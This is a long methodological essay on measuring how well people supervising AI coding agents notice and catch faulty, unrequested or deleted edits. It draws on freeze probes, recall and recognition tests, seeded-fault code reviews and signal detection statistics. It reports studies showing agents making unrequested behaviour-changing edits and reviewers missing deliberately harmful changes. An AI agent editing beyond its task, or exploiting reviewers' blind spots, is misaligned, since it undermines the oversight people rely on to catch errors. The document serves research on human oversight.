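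The study of 12 controllers supports the same conclusion. Two of its other scenarios contained planted errors, such as a pilot repeating an instruction wrongly. The controllers caught 50% of these errors alone and 54% with an assistant. Neither SAGAT nor SPAM scores predicted how many errors they caught alone. In the scenario with the assistant, SAGAT answers about the present accounted for 20% of the variation in errors caught. With 12 people and four scored errors per scenario, Durso and colleagues could have missed a fairly strong relationship, but their results give no reason to substitute a probe score for a catch rate.

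They also found that controllers could do well on SAGAT questions about the present and badly on those about the future, or the reverse. The four with the first pattern left an average of 24 control actions undone at the end, compared with 8 for the two with the reverse pattern. A single total would have hidden this difference, which is another reason to score the levels separately.

### Memory, interruptions and teaching people what to watch

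Two findings weigh against the most common objection to freeze probes, that they measure memory. If they mainly measured memory, people with better working memory should score higher, but a meta-analysis reported by Moens and colleagues found no such relationship. Answers given several minutes into a freeze also seem to be about as good as earlier ones.

This doesn't fully answer the objection. People may not memorize a detail that is always on the screen, however good their memory is, and controllers are sometimes surprisingly bad at SAGAT questions about things they could normally read. How much this matters depends on the job. A reviewer with the diff open can look up a file's name, but the payroll team member who takes a call about a payslip on Monday won't think to open the diff unless she remembers that the agent made a change to overtime.

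Critics also say that freezes disrupt the work, or that people behave differently when they expect a quiz. One experiment tested both objections with six former military fighter pilots, who flew 90 simulated missions. On a third of the missions they knew that no stop would come, on another third they expected a stop that never came, and on the rest the simulation froze for two minutes. The pilots shot down almost the same number of enemy aircraft in all three conditions, and the differences in their own losses could be due to chance. However, six pilots are too few to rule out a modest effect, and some of the reviews that Moens and colleagues collected call SAGAT intrusive.

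A pause could also help a code reviewer by giving her time to think. Researchers can check for this by leaving half of the review sessions uninterrupted and comparing how many faults reviewers find with and without pauses.

Freeze questions can also teach people what to watch, and this is a bigger risk in reviews of agents' edits than in aviation. A pilot has to watch altitude anyway, so a question about it tells her little about what to watch. But a reviewer may not think about overtime until a question mentions it, and she can then check it when the diff returns. Her answers at the first freeze are therefore the least influenced by the questions. If scores on overtime questions jump between the first freeze and the second, the earlier questions probably prompted reviewers to check overtime.

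This limits how much researchers can learn from each person. In aviation, 30 to 60 answers per question for each display have usually been enough, and one pilot can supply several of them. But a question about a particular stray edit by an agent may need a new reviewer for nearly every answer.

### The record with AI agents

No published study seems to have used freeze probes on people supervising coding agents or other language-model agents. The evidence on the method comes from aviation, driving and control rooms, and more recently from health care.

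Studies of agents have asked people to rate their own awareness instead. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave 16 developers a dashboard for supervising several coding agents at once. The developers completed small work items at a 63% higher rate than in matched tasks without the dashboard and reported better situational awareness. They didn't report significantly more control over the agents or more success in redirecting them.

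The rise in reported awareness is weak evidence that the developers knew more about what their agents had done. According to Moens and colleagues, most studies find no significant correlation between self-ratings and scores on SAGAT or SPAM. Self-ratings seem to follow confidence and workload, and people whose task went well tend to rate their awareness higher. The developers with the dashboard got more done, which alone could have raised their ratings. The air traffic controllers rated their own awareness at 45 out of 51 on average, although they caught only about half of the planted errors in other scenarios.

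A freeze probe would fit this kind of study easily. The experimenter could pause all the agents, blank the dashboard, and ask the participant which agent had last edited a given file and whether any two agents were changing the same function.

### Tests given after the work

Researchers can avoid interrupting the work by asking their questions after it ends. In free recall, they ask the reviewer to list everything the agent changed, then compare her list with the log. The question contains no hint about overtime, so a reviewer who brings it up almost certainly noticed the change. If she doesn't mention it, the result is harder to interpret, because she may have seen the line and thought it too small to list. Researchers also need to decide in advance how to score vague answers. For example, "something with overtime" could count as registering the change but not as understanding it.

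Cued recall adds a hint, such as "What did the agent change in the helper file?" Some reviewers who left overtime off their list will now describe the new rounding, which means they knew about it all along. But a hint can also supply the answer. "What did the agent do to overtime?" implies that it changed something there, and rounding is a natural guess. Some cues should therefore name files the agent never changed.

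In a recognition test, the reviewer reads statements and says which ones describe real changes. Some of the statements are lures, which describe changes the researchers invented. For the payroll program, a real item would be "Overtime now rounds down to the quarter hour," and a lure might be "Lunch breaks now round to the quarter hour."

Lures let researchers detect guessing, because a reviewer who guesses accepts lures as well as real changes. For example, a test might have eight real changes and eight lures. One reviewer accepts all eight real changes and six lures, while another accepts six real changes and one lure. If the researchers counted only real changes, the first reviewer would look better, although she said yes to nearly everything. Subtracting the accepted lures gives her a score of 2 and the other reviewer a score of 5. This correction is rough, and researchers can use d′ for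 a more rigorous one.

The lures, which are false statements about what the agent changed, have to be believable, or people will reject them as implausible. A good source would be edits that the same agent made in other attempts at the task but not in this one. Researchers still have to check each lure against the log, in case it is true.

A lure can also test whether a reviewer noticed the details of a change. A reviewer who accepts the false statement "Overtime now rounds up to the quarter hour" may have noticed that the rounding changed but not which way. Some participants should see the true version and others the false one, because anyone who sees both can work out that at least one is wrong.

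If the same people take all three tests, free recall has to come first and recognition last, because seeing the recognition statements earlier would show them what to write in their free recall lists.

### Why the delay matters

A reviewer who can't describe the new rounding on Monday may never have noticed it, or she may have noticed it on Friday and forgotten. Suppose 20 reviewers take the test right after Friday's review, and 12 of them describe the new rounding. Another 20 take it on Monday, and 5 do. If the groups are otherwise alike, about 40% of reviewers never noticed the change, and another 35% forgot it over the weekend. A clearer diff might help those who never noticed, but those who forgot need a written record they can find again.

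The two groups should contain different people. Testing the same reviewers twice would spoil the comparison, because the Friday test would remind them of the change and give them practice recalling it.

After a delay, people are also more likely to accept a lure that fits the gist of the real changes, because they generally remember gist longer than details. By Monday, a reviewer who remembers only "a lot of date fixes" might accept almost any invented change to dates. She may also have heard about the overtime line from a colleague at lunch. In that case she knows about the change but didn't learn of it from the diff, so researchers should ask how she found out.

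### Working code that its developer can't explain

Another kind of test asks people to explain a change in their own words. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, used it with ten experienced developers, who worked with the coding agent GitHub Copilot on a web application for golf tournaments. None had seen the application's roughly 67,000 lines of code before. They had up to two hours and 15 minutes for six tasks, and had to finish each one before starting the next. Their performance score was how many of 136 automated tests passed.

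After finishing each task, and at the end for any unfinished task, the developers explained how they had approached it and how their solution worked. The first answer earned up to 3 points and the second up to 4. Three language models graded every answer by majority vote, checking the second against the code the developer had submitted. On the second answer, a developer who misdescribed a central mechanism got 1 point, and one who correctly explained several mechanisms across much of the change got 4. Only the first two tasks counted, so the maximum score was 14.

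For eight of the ten developers, both scores fell in the same half of the group. The other two each had one score in the upper half and one in the lower half.

| Developer | Tests passed, of 136 | Understanding, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| P06 | 112 | 0 |
| P08 | 31 | 10 |

P06 passed exactly as many tests as the first four tasks contained, and told the interviewer, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." Nearly 30% of P06's prompts asked the agent to check its own work. P08 passed fewer tests than the first two tasks contained, so P08 was explaining partly unfinished code.

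Two people can't show how common either pattern is, and Qiao and colleagues treat them as individual cases. The understanding score also combines process and solution, so a developer could earn 6 of the 14 points just for a coherent account of the process. P08's 10 points must include at least 4 of the 8 for the solution, which is respectable but not outstanding. P06's zero is clearer evidence that someone can deliver four working features and be unable to say how they work, though we don't know what P06 could have worked out with the code on the screen.

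An explanation test can miss whether someone noticed a small stray edit. Under these rules, a payroll reviewer who described the date fix thoroughly could earn full marks without mentioning the new overtime rounding, because the top score requires only that she cover a substantial part of the change. To find out whether she noticed the rounding, researchers need to ask about it specifically after she has finished explaining.

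### Scoring a team

One team member missing a change may not matter if the right colleague knows about it. Moens and colleagues distinguish team situation awareness, the combined awareness of all members, from shared situation awareness, the overlap in their awareness. Freeze probes can measure both if all members answer at the same time without talking to each other.

Suppose the member of the payroll team who asked for the date fix also prepares the year-end report. The second member reviews the code, and the third answers employees' questions about their pay. Researchers ask all three about four facts:

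| Fact | Asked for the fix | Reviewed it | Answers pay questions | Who most needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month-end pay periods now fall in the right month | Knows | Knows | Knows | The reviewer |
| The tests cover only whole hours of overtime | Knows | Knows | Doesn't know | The reviewer |
| Overtime now rounds down | Knows | Knows | Doesn't know | The one who answers pay questions |
| The year-end report still has the date bug | Doesn't know | Doesn't know | Knows | The one who asked for the fix |

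The three members got 8 of 12 answers right (67%). Each of the four facts was known to at least one member, so by that count the team's knowledge was complete. Only one fact was known to all three, an overlap of 25%. The person who most needed each fact knew it in two of the four cases.

These scores suggest different remedies. The team doesn't need to find out anything more about the agent's work, because its members already know all four facts between them. But the person who will take the angry phone calls doesn't know about the rounding, and the person who will prepare the year-end report doesn't know that it is still wrong. A short conversation would fix both problems, but the average of 67% doesn't show that.

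More overlap isn't always better, since three people who all study every line of every diff would overlap perfectly but have little time for other work. Still, Moens and colleagues report one review in which shared awareness, calculated from SAGAT scores, predicted overall team performance.

Researchers should count overlap only among correct answers. If two members both say that the program pays 2¼ hours for 2 hours and 10 minutes of overtime, they agree, but they are describing the old program. Before the session starts, researchers should also write down who needs to know each fact. Otherwise they may be tempted to decide afterwards that the people who knew a fact were the ones who needed it.

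## Reviews with seeded changes

Researchers can test whether a reviewer would object to a change, and not just whether she knows about it, by giving her a realistic review with planted faults and counting how many she reports.

### Planted faults before AI agents

Researchers used this method on human work long before AI agents existed. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a test of peer review in which researchers added nine major and five minor errors to three articles already accepted for publication. They sent the articles to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each article, and on average they found three or fewer of the nine major errors.

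For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. The code didn't check what users typed. In one version, this allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types database commands where the program expects data. In the other, the program accepted negative amounts, which users could exploit. The invitation mentioned only research on improving code review, so that participants wouldn't look for security flaws to please the researchers.

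The code also contained an ordinary bug to check whether participants were making an effort. If most people who missed the security flaw had also missed the bug, they might not have been trying. About half of the participants found the bug.

Of the 80 people who got the textbook flaw, 52 found it, compared with 14 of the 66 who got the other flaw. Unchecked input caused both flaws, so a single catch rate for that category would have been of little use.

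### Building the test

To test how well people review agents' edits, researchers can give an agent a task, correct any mistakes it makes, and then add mistakes of their own. For a silent defect, they also confirm that the visible checks still pass.

Braz and colleagues wrote new code so that no participant would already know it. This is fair, but people new to the payroll program can't know that rounding overtime down breaks the team's pay rules unless the researchers give them the rules in writing. Participants would then have a list to check the code against, which real reviewers often lack.

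Somebody else should then search the material for faults that the researchers didn't plant. Braz and colleagues asked two senior developers to do this, and revised the code over nine trial sessions. Trial sessions can also reveal faults that are too easy or practically impossible to find.

**Clean items.** Some of the material should contain no faults. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) illustrates this with an experiment on assertions, which are lines of code that check whether a result has some required property. The researchers collected 26 short functions, each with one correct and one incorrect AI-written assertion, and asked 86 programmers to judge ten assertions each.

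The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so they could tell the difference, but not well. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. They would have looked fairly competent if tested only on correct assertions, and as if they were guessing at random if tested only on incorrect ones.

Clean items have to be free of accidental errors as well as planted ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI review systems. The best system caught 71 of the errors but made 512 comments in all. The papers probably had other errors too, so Litvak couldn't tell how many of the remaining comments were false alarms.

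The instructions researchers give participants can change the result more than almost anything else. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) seeded two security flaws in code for registering users. The code wrote passwords to an error log and protected stored passwords with an outdated method.

| Instruction | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|
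| Review the code | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Review the code for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

Two other groups also got a checklist, but did no better than the group told to look for security problems, even when every item on the list was relevant to the code. The first row of the table is closer to what an ordinary review would catch, and the second is closer to what similar people can catch when they know what kind of fault to look for. A payroll experiment would likewise get different catch rates depending on whether it told reviewers to "review this as you normally would" or "find any edits that nobody asked for".

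**Counterbalancing.** Reviewers get tired, learn as they go, and usually read files in the order shown. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) therefore gave 106 developers five files, with one fault in the first file and another in the last. They swapped those two files for half of the developers, and renamed the files so that both orders looked alphabetical.

One fault denied a 10% discount to some customers who were due it. The odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last. If 60% of reviewers found it in the first file, for example, about 35% would find it in the last. The position of the other fault, a missing command, made no difference. If the discount fault had always been in the last file, it would have looked harder to find than it was.

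It also helps to include the fault in only half of the participants' copies of the file. In the payroll case, everyone would review the helper file, but only half would see the new overtime rule in it. If some reviewers complain about overtime when their copy doesn't have the new rule, the researchers will know that such complaints aren't always evidence of noticing the change.

**The rule for a catch.** Before seeing any answers, researchers have to decide what counts as catching a change. A payroll reviewer might respond in several ways:

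| What the reviewer does | Noticed the new rounding? | Judged it wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks why the helper file is in the pull request | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| Asks whether overtime is meant to round down now | Yes | Not sure yet |
| Writes that overtime must round to the nearest quarter hour | Yes | Yes |
| Restores the old line without comment | Yes | Probably |

A study of noticing should count the second response as a catch, though a study of fault finding might not. Two people should sort the responses independently, without knowing which version each reviewer saw.

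A catch rate can be nearly meaningless if the rule for what counts as a catch is too loose. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, gave 55 programming students a tool that suggested the next line of code. The tool occasionally suggested a deliberately wrong line, such as one that counted down instead of up. An ethics board approved keeping this from the students. Students failed the check if they accepted the wrong line and passed if they did anything else, including ignoring it.

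Students ignored an average of 36 suggestions each and accepted only 18. They failed a check by accepting a wrong line, so a student who ignored every suggestion without reading it would have passed every check. This rule also partly explains why Hutchison and colleagues found that students who accepted more suggestions with the Tab key failed more checks.

Researchers also need to count false alarms, as in the code-inspection experiment in *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009).

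### Wrong edits, unrequested edits and deletions

In a wrong edit, the agent tries to do what the user asked but makes a mistake. The payroll agent might fix month-end dates for every month except February. The reviewer can catch this by comparing the edit with the request.

The request is less helpful for spotting an unrequested edit involving overtime, because it doesn't mention overtime. The reviewer first has to realise that the edit has nothing to do with the task. Researchers can also find it hard to say which edits are unrequested, because most fixes require some changes elsewhere.

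*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) has a workable rule. An edit outside the target functions is extra if the human solution has no corresponding edit and the agent's code doesn't mechanically require it. A new helper function that the date fix calls would not be extra, but the new overtime rounding would be.

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* uses a more mechanical test. The researchers undid each block of changed lines separately, reran the task's tests, and classed the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in developers' own patches. Of the agents' unneeded blocks that the researchers examined further, 89% changed what the program did, for example by making it report an error on some inputs.

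The 11% is an upper limit, because tests don't cover everything a developer wants. Undoing a necessary payroll fix would also leave the tests passing if none of them covered it. Still, the result suggests that an unrequested edit that alters behaviour is realistic to seed. Leftover debugging code would be less realistic, because only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded blocks came from steps where the agent was exploring or debugging. Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded blocks while writing the fix itself, which is also how the overtime line got into the payroll patch.

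A deletion leaves nothing to see in the new version. Suppose the agent removes the one-line check that stops the program from paying the same invoice twice. A diff would show the deleted line, but someone reading only the new file would have to think of the check and realise it is missing.

Litvak's AI reviewers, which saw only the edited papers, together caught 93 of the 100 planted errors. All seven that they missed were deletions, including the removal of a paper's statement that it reported all its measures and exclusions. People may find different errors difficult to catch, though.

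Evidence from medicine concerns people but doesn't settle the question either. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* summarises a study in which physicians missed an average of two thirds of the faulty AI-drafted replies to patients. The faults included factual errors and harmful omissions. To compare the two directly, researchers could alter a sentence for some reviewers and delete it for others. For example, if a payroll manual requires a manager's approval for more than ten hours of overtime, one group could see "twelve hours" and the other could see the manual without the rule.

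The answer form needs to let reviewers report deletions, since they can't click on a line that isn't there. The most capable models that Laban and colleagues tested got content wrong more often than they deleted it, so a test meant to resemble those models' work should contain more content errors than deletions.

### A test with a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment of this kind with an AI agent. Thirty-six people aged 19 to 35 each completed six short Python tasks. Most rated themselves intermediate programmers, while six rated themselves beginners and seven advanced.

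In each task, participants read a list of requirements and asked an agent to write one function. The agent put its code straight into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent, and reopen the requirements. Before submitting, they had to pass automated checks whose contents they couldn't see. The instructions explained that these checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code was right.

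The six tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, silently defective for another, and visibly broken for the third. The silently defective code passed the checks, while the visibly broken code failed them and a comment explained the problem. Dissanayake and colleagues varied the order of the three conditions and of the two task sets between participants. After the first round, they showed participants how their three solutions had done.

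One participant didn't do the last silent-defect task, which left 71. Participants resolved the defect in 28 of them, or 39%.

| Task | Silent defect | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merges classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| List who attended each class | Lists a person in only one class | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Report each machine's current status | Uses the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) |
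| Order a waiting list | Uses a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Merge duplicate tags, ignoring capitals | Treats capitals as different again when sorting | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Add up members' bills | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 (75%) |

This spread matters more than the average, because a study with six defects like the one in the billing task would have made the same people look like good reviewers. The 39% therefore applies only to these six defects, and even a narrow interval estimate wouldn't make it a general rate for people who review agents' code. Dissanayake and colleagues hadn't seen such large differences between defects in their trial sessions, which involved only six people.

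Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unresolved defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't.

Programming skill helped participants resolve the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups are very small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

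### Where the reviews went wrong

Dissanayake and colleagues also used participants' messages, test runs and edits to work out how far each review got. In the billing task, rerunning the supplied example would produce a result that looked correct. So would a test with a cancelled charge, even though it addressed one of the task's requirements. To expose the defect, the participant had to try something like a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund, which should leave a balance of zero. They then had to notice that the answer was wrong and repair the code.

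Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 tasks. They checked something specific to the task in 40, and produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 of those. They recognised the defect in 30 and resolved it in 26. They resolved two more defects without a task-specific check.

| How the task ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
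| Tested a requirement, but not one that exposed the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't resolve it | 4 |
| Resolved it after a targeted check | 26 |
| Resolved it another way | 2 |

In two thirds of the misses (29 of 43), participants did not check for anything in particular. Some participants had asked the agent to check its own code or had run tests that it wrote. One who caught a defect explained that "the supplied example did not test case-insensitive behavior", so they had tried it themselves.

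Once participants had revealing evidence, they recognised the defect in 30 of 35 tasks. Some participants probably chose the right test example because they already suspected the defect, so reviewers might recognise it less often if they were simply given that example.

The counts also depend on judgements about what each message or test was for. A second researcher independently coded about a quarter of the material and agreed with the first on 75% of it. That is decent agreement, but a few of the 71 tasks could easily belong in a neighbouring row.

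The catch rate also depends on what counts as a catch. Dissanayake and colleagues counted a defect as caught only if the participant resolved it. If recognising it had been enough, the catch rate would have been about 45% instead of 39%.

### Time, eye movements and heart rate

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't. Repairing a defect also takes time, so this doesn't show that slower reviewers catch more. The tasks that took longest also didn't have the best results. Only one person resolved the task with back-to-back classes, which took 8.7 minutes on average, while nine resolved the billing task, which took 6.1 minutes.

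Participants spent 62% of the time without typing when they resolved a defect and 43% when they didn't. They may have been reading and thinking, but the keyboard records can't show this. Studies that treat every keystroke or click as a sign of engagement could therefore underrate the most careful reviewers.

Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, on a five-point scale. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points higher for the task in which they resolved the defect. Comparing ratings between people was less informative, since people use rating scales differently. Participants gave their ratings after the work, so finding a defect may have made them feel thorough.

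Smart glasses recorded where participants looked. Their eyes came to rest 147 times a minute in the tasks they resolved, compared with 167 in the tasks they didn't. But among the 16 people who had one success and one miss, the difference was reversed, so the overall pattern probably reflects differences between people more than differences between good and bad reviews. After Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for time on task and other factors, the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

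The bodily measures were even less useful. The pulse readings from the glasses were too noisy to analyse. A watch recorded heart and breathing measures, which didn't reliably differ between correct, silently defective and visibly broken code, or between defects that participants resolved and those they missed. The researchers averaged the measures over whole tasks, so they could have missed a brief reaction to something suspicious.

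### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues expected people to check the agent's next piece of work more carefully after a visible failure. In interviews before the experiment, one AI user said a made-up citation had "snapped me out of it".

Overall, participants resolved about two in five silent defects, whether these came before or after the visible failure in the same round. How soon the defect followed the failure may have mattered, though. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after the visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

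The evidence that people relax after the agent gets something right is thin, though the idea is plausible. The 11 tasks came from only six people, so one or two weak programmers could account for much of the difference. Those six also met the silent defect at the end of both rounds, when they may have been tired. The difference remained statistically significant after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty (p = 0.02), but that doesn't make up for the small sample. They call the result suggestive.

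### What a miss means

The defects in *Looks Fine to Me* were in code the agent had just written. Participants had no older, correct version to compare it with, and they all knew the function was new. Someone who missed the refund defect may have misjudged the code rather than overlooked it.

The catch rate therefore mixes noticing with judging. The stages separate the two in a few cases, such as the five tasks in which participants had evidence of the defect in front of them but didn't recognise it. They can't do this for the 23 tasks with only general checks.

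The billing task's requirements mentioned refunds, so a patient reviewer could have tested each requirement. In the payroll example, no list of requirements for a date fix would include keeping overtime the same. People might therefore do worse on unrequested edits than these results suggest, though they might do better if an unrelated edit looks out of place in the diff.

The 2021 experiment on unchecked input included a second stage that helps separate noticing from judging. After the first review, Braz and colleagues told participants that the code contained a security flaw, without saying what it was or where. Of the 80 people who had missed it, 20 then found it: 13 of the 28 whose code had the textbook flaw, but only 7 of the 52 whose code had the other one.

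Most of those 20 evidently knew enough to find the flaw but had been looking for other things. A few said they had seen it the first time but weren't sure it was a problem, so not reporting it didn't mean they hadn't noticed it. The results for the 60 who still missed it are harder to interpret, because some said they lacked the knowledge, while others had mistaken the ordinary bug for the security flaw.

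A third stage, in which researchers point to the changed line at the end of the review and ask whether it is correct, would help with those 60. Kaufman and Murali showed programmers each assertion and asked whether it was correct. The programmers could hardly have overlooked the assertions, but they still accepted about half of the incorrect ones.

Suppose 40 people review the payroll change and 12 report the new rounding. The researchers tell the other 28 that the agent made an edit nobody asked for, and 10 of them find it. The researchers then show the remaining 18 the old and new lines next to the pay rules. Eleven say the new line is wrong, and seven say it's fine.

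The 10 needed a reason to search. The 11 can judge the change but couldn't find it, so a clearer display might help them. The seven can't judge it even with everything in view, so a brighter colour in the diff won't help them. The researchers should also point to some harmless lines, since people may call a line wrong just because someone pointed to it.

### Short tasks and suspicious participants

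Each task in *Looks Fine to Me* involved a single function and usually took less than 15 minutes. A real review may cover many files, and the reviewer may not have watched the agent work. Participants also had little to lose, and one said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would check more if the work were serious. The catch rate could be higher than in real reviews because participants had less code to search, or lower because they had less reason to search it.

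In a longer test, *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), more than 100 developers worked with AI agents for about five hours, and 94% failed to detect deliberately harmful changes.

Researchers also choose seeded defects partly because they are easy to score. The six Python defects each broke one stated requirement, and a single well-chosen example could expose each of them. Agents' natural mistakes may be vaguer or spread over several files. Litvak raises the same problem with errors planted in research papers. Nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers, so a reviewer's score on an even mixture may be a poor measure of how well they catch the errors that matter most.

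Participants also learn to expect faults. They resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. They saw their results between rounds, and one concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". Practice with the tasks may also have helped.

They didn't check more often in the second round, since they had already done some extra checking in over 90% of tasks in the first round. But they recognised the defect in 19 of the 20 tasks where they had evidence of it, up from 11 of 15.

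The first-round figure is thus a better estimate of how unsuspecting reviewers perform, although half of the participants had already seen the agent's code fail visibly by then. Researchers can avoid this problem by withholding all results until the end and reporting the first seeded defect separately from later ones. They can also add more clean tasks, since two thirds of the tasks in this experiment contained a fault, and the rarity of faults in ordinary work may affect how well people search. Adding clean tasks takes more time. If only one task in ten contained a silent defect, each participant would have to do 20 tasks instead of six to encounter two such defects.

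## Turning catches and misses into numbers

Suppose Ana and Ben review the same 40 edits from the payroll agent. Researchers put a fault in 20 of them and checked that the other 20 are sound. Ben objects to 16 of the faulty edits and Ana to 12, so his catch rate is 80% and hers is 60%. But Ben also objects to 8 of the sound edits, while Ana objects to 2. His catch rate is higher partly because he objects to more edits overall, faulty or sound.

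### Separating skill from suspicion

A person's false-alarm rate is the share of sound items they call faulty, here 40% for Ben and 10% for Ana. Signal detection theory combines this with the catch rate, or hit rate, to measure separately how well someone tells faulty items from sound ones and how readily they call items faulty. Psychologists first applied the theory to perception tasks, such as listening for a tone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring AI systems as the same kind of task.

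Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain the reasoning in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. Faulty edits look more suspicious to the reviewer on average, but some sound edits look more suspicious than some faulty ones. She objects to any edit that looks suspicious enough to pass her threshold, called the criterion. If she lowers it, she catches more faults but raises more false alarms. She can improve one rate without worsening the other only if faulty and sound edits look more different to her.

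Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average faulty edit and the average sound one on this scale of suspicion, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance between the reviewer's threshold and the neutral point halfway between those averages.

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] ÷ 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Someone who can't tell the two kinds apart has a d′ of 0. A positive c means the person is reluctant to object, and a negative c means they object readily.

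| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| z(hit rate) | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −1.28 | −0.25 |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.09 |
| c | 0.51 | −0.29 |

Ben catches more faults, but Ana is better at telling faulty edits from sound ones. If she objected to 40% of the sound edits, as he does, she would catch 90% of the faults. If he objected to only 10% of the sound edits, he would catch about 43% of the faults.

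Ana and Ben therefore need different help. Ana could catch more by reporting problems when she is less sure of them, while Ben needs to know the code or the pay rules better. Stanislaw and Todorov give a similar example from factories, where inspectors often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in their criterion, so a remedy for declining sensitivity would fail.

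The programmers who judged AI-written assertions (49% hits, 26% false alarms) had a d′ of about 0.62 and a c of about 0.33, so they discriminated poorly and leaned towards accepting. Kaufman and Murali also give results for single functions. For a function that lists the elements two lists share, programmers rejected the incorrect assertion 10% of the time and the correct one 8% of the time. For a function about matching parentheses, they rejected each 82% of the time. d′ is close to zero for both functions, although the catch rates alone make the first fault look very hard to spot and the second easy. Only a dozen or so people judged each assertion, so the exact figures are uncertain.

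A catch rate close to 100% also has little room to rise. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models caught over 99% of the bad recommendations, however detailed the accompanying explanation was. But in the model that the explanations affected most, false alarms rose from 58% to 96% as the explanations became more elaborate. The checkers in this study were AI models, but a study of people that counted only catches could miss the same kind of change.

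### Practical problems with d′

Short tests often produce rates of 0% or 100%, for which z is infinite. Stanislaw and Todorov describe one remedy, which is to add 0.5 to both the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to both the number of faulty items and the number of sound items, before calculating the rates. In the recognition test with eight real changes and eight lures, this gives a d′ of 1.00 for the reviewer who accepted all the real changes and six lures, and 1.56 for the reviewer who accepted six real changes and one lure.

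With this correction, the d′ for a perfect score depends on the length of the test. Someone who makes no mistakes gets a d′ of 3.05 on a test with 4 faulty and 12 sound edits, but 3.65 on one with 8 and 24. Researchers should therefore compare people only on tests of similar length.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as one sound item. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of the faults in a long diff and makes two unfounded complaints. If the diff has 20 sound blocks of changed code, her false-alarm rate is 10% and her d′ is 1.53. If they count its 400 sound lines instead, the rate falls to 0.5% and d′ rises to 2.83 for the same review. Whole edits or blocks are usually better units, because people don't make a separate decision about every line.

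d′ is independent of the criterion only if people's suspicion of faulty items and of sound items follows bell curves of equal width. Seeded faults may well vary more than sound edits, since some are blatant and others nearly invisible. Researchers can't detect this from yes-or-no answers, but they can from ratings, for example on a scale from "certainly sound" to "certainly wrong". They can then plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each point on the scale. The area under that curve estimates how often a person shown one faulty and one sound edit would pick out the faulty one, which doesn't depend on how readily they object.

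### How precise a catch rate is

In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Another 71 attempts by similar people on the same defects would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, runs from about 29% to 51%. If p is the observed share and n the number of attempts, the interval is

[p + 1.96²/(2n) ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 1.96²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + 1.96²/n).

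The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives almost the same answer here but is unreliable when counts are small. For the defect that 1 of 12 people resolved, it gives a range of −7% to 24%, which includes impossible negative values, while Wilson's formula gives 1% to 35%.

Both formulas treat the 71 attempts as independent, but 35 people made two attempts each, and all the attempts involved the same six defects.

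Researchers usually learn less from two attempts by one person than from one attempt each by two people, because a skilled programmer is likely to succeed both times. If each person makes k attempts and r is the correlation between the same person's attempts, n attempts give about as much information as n ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, the 71 attempts would be equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the interval would widen to 28–53%.

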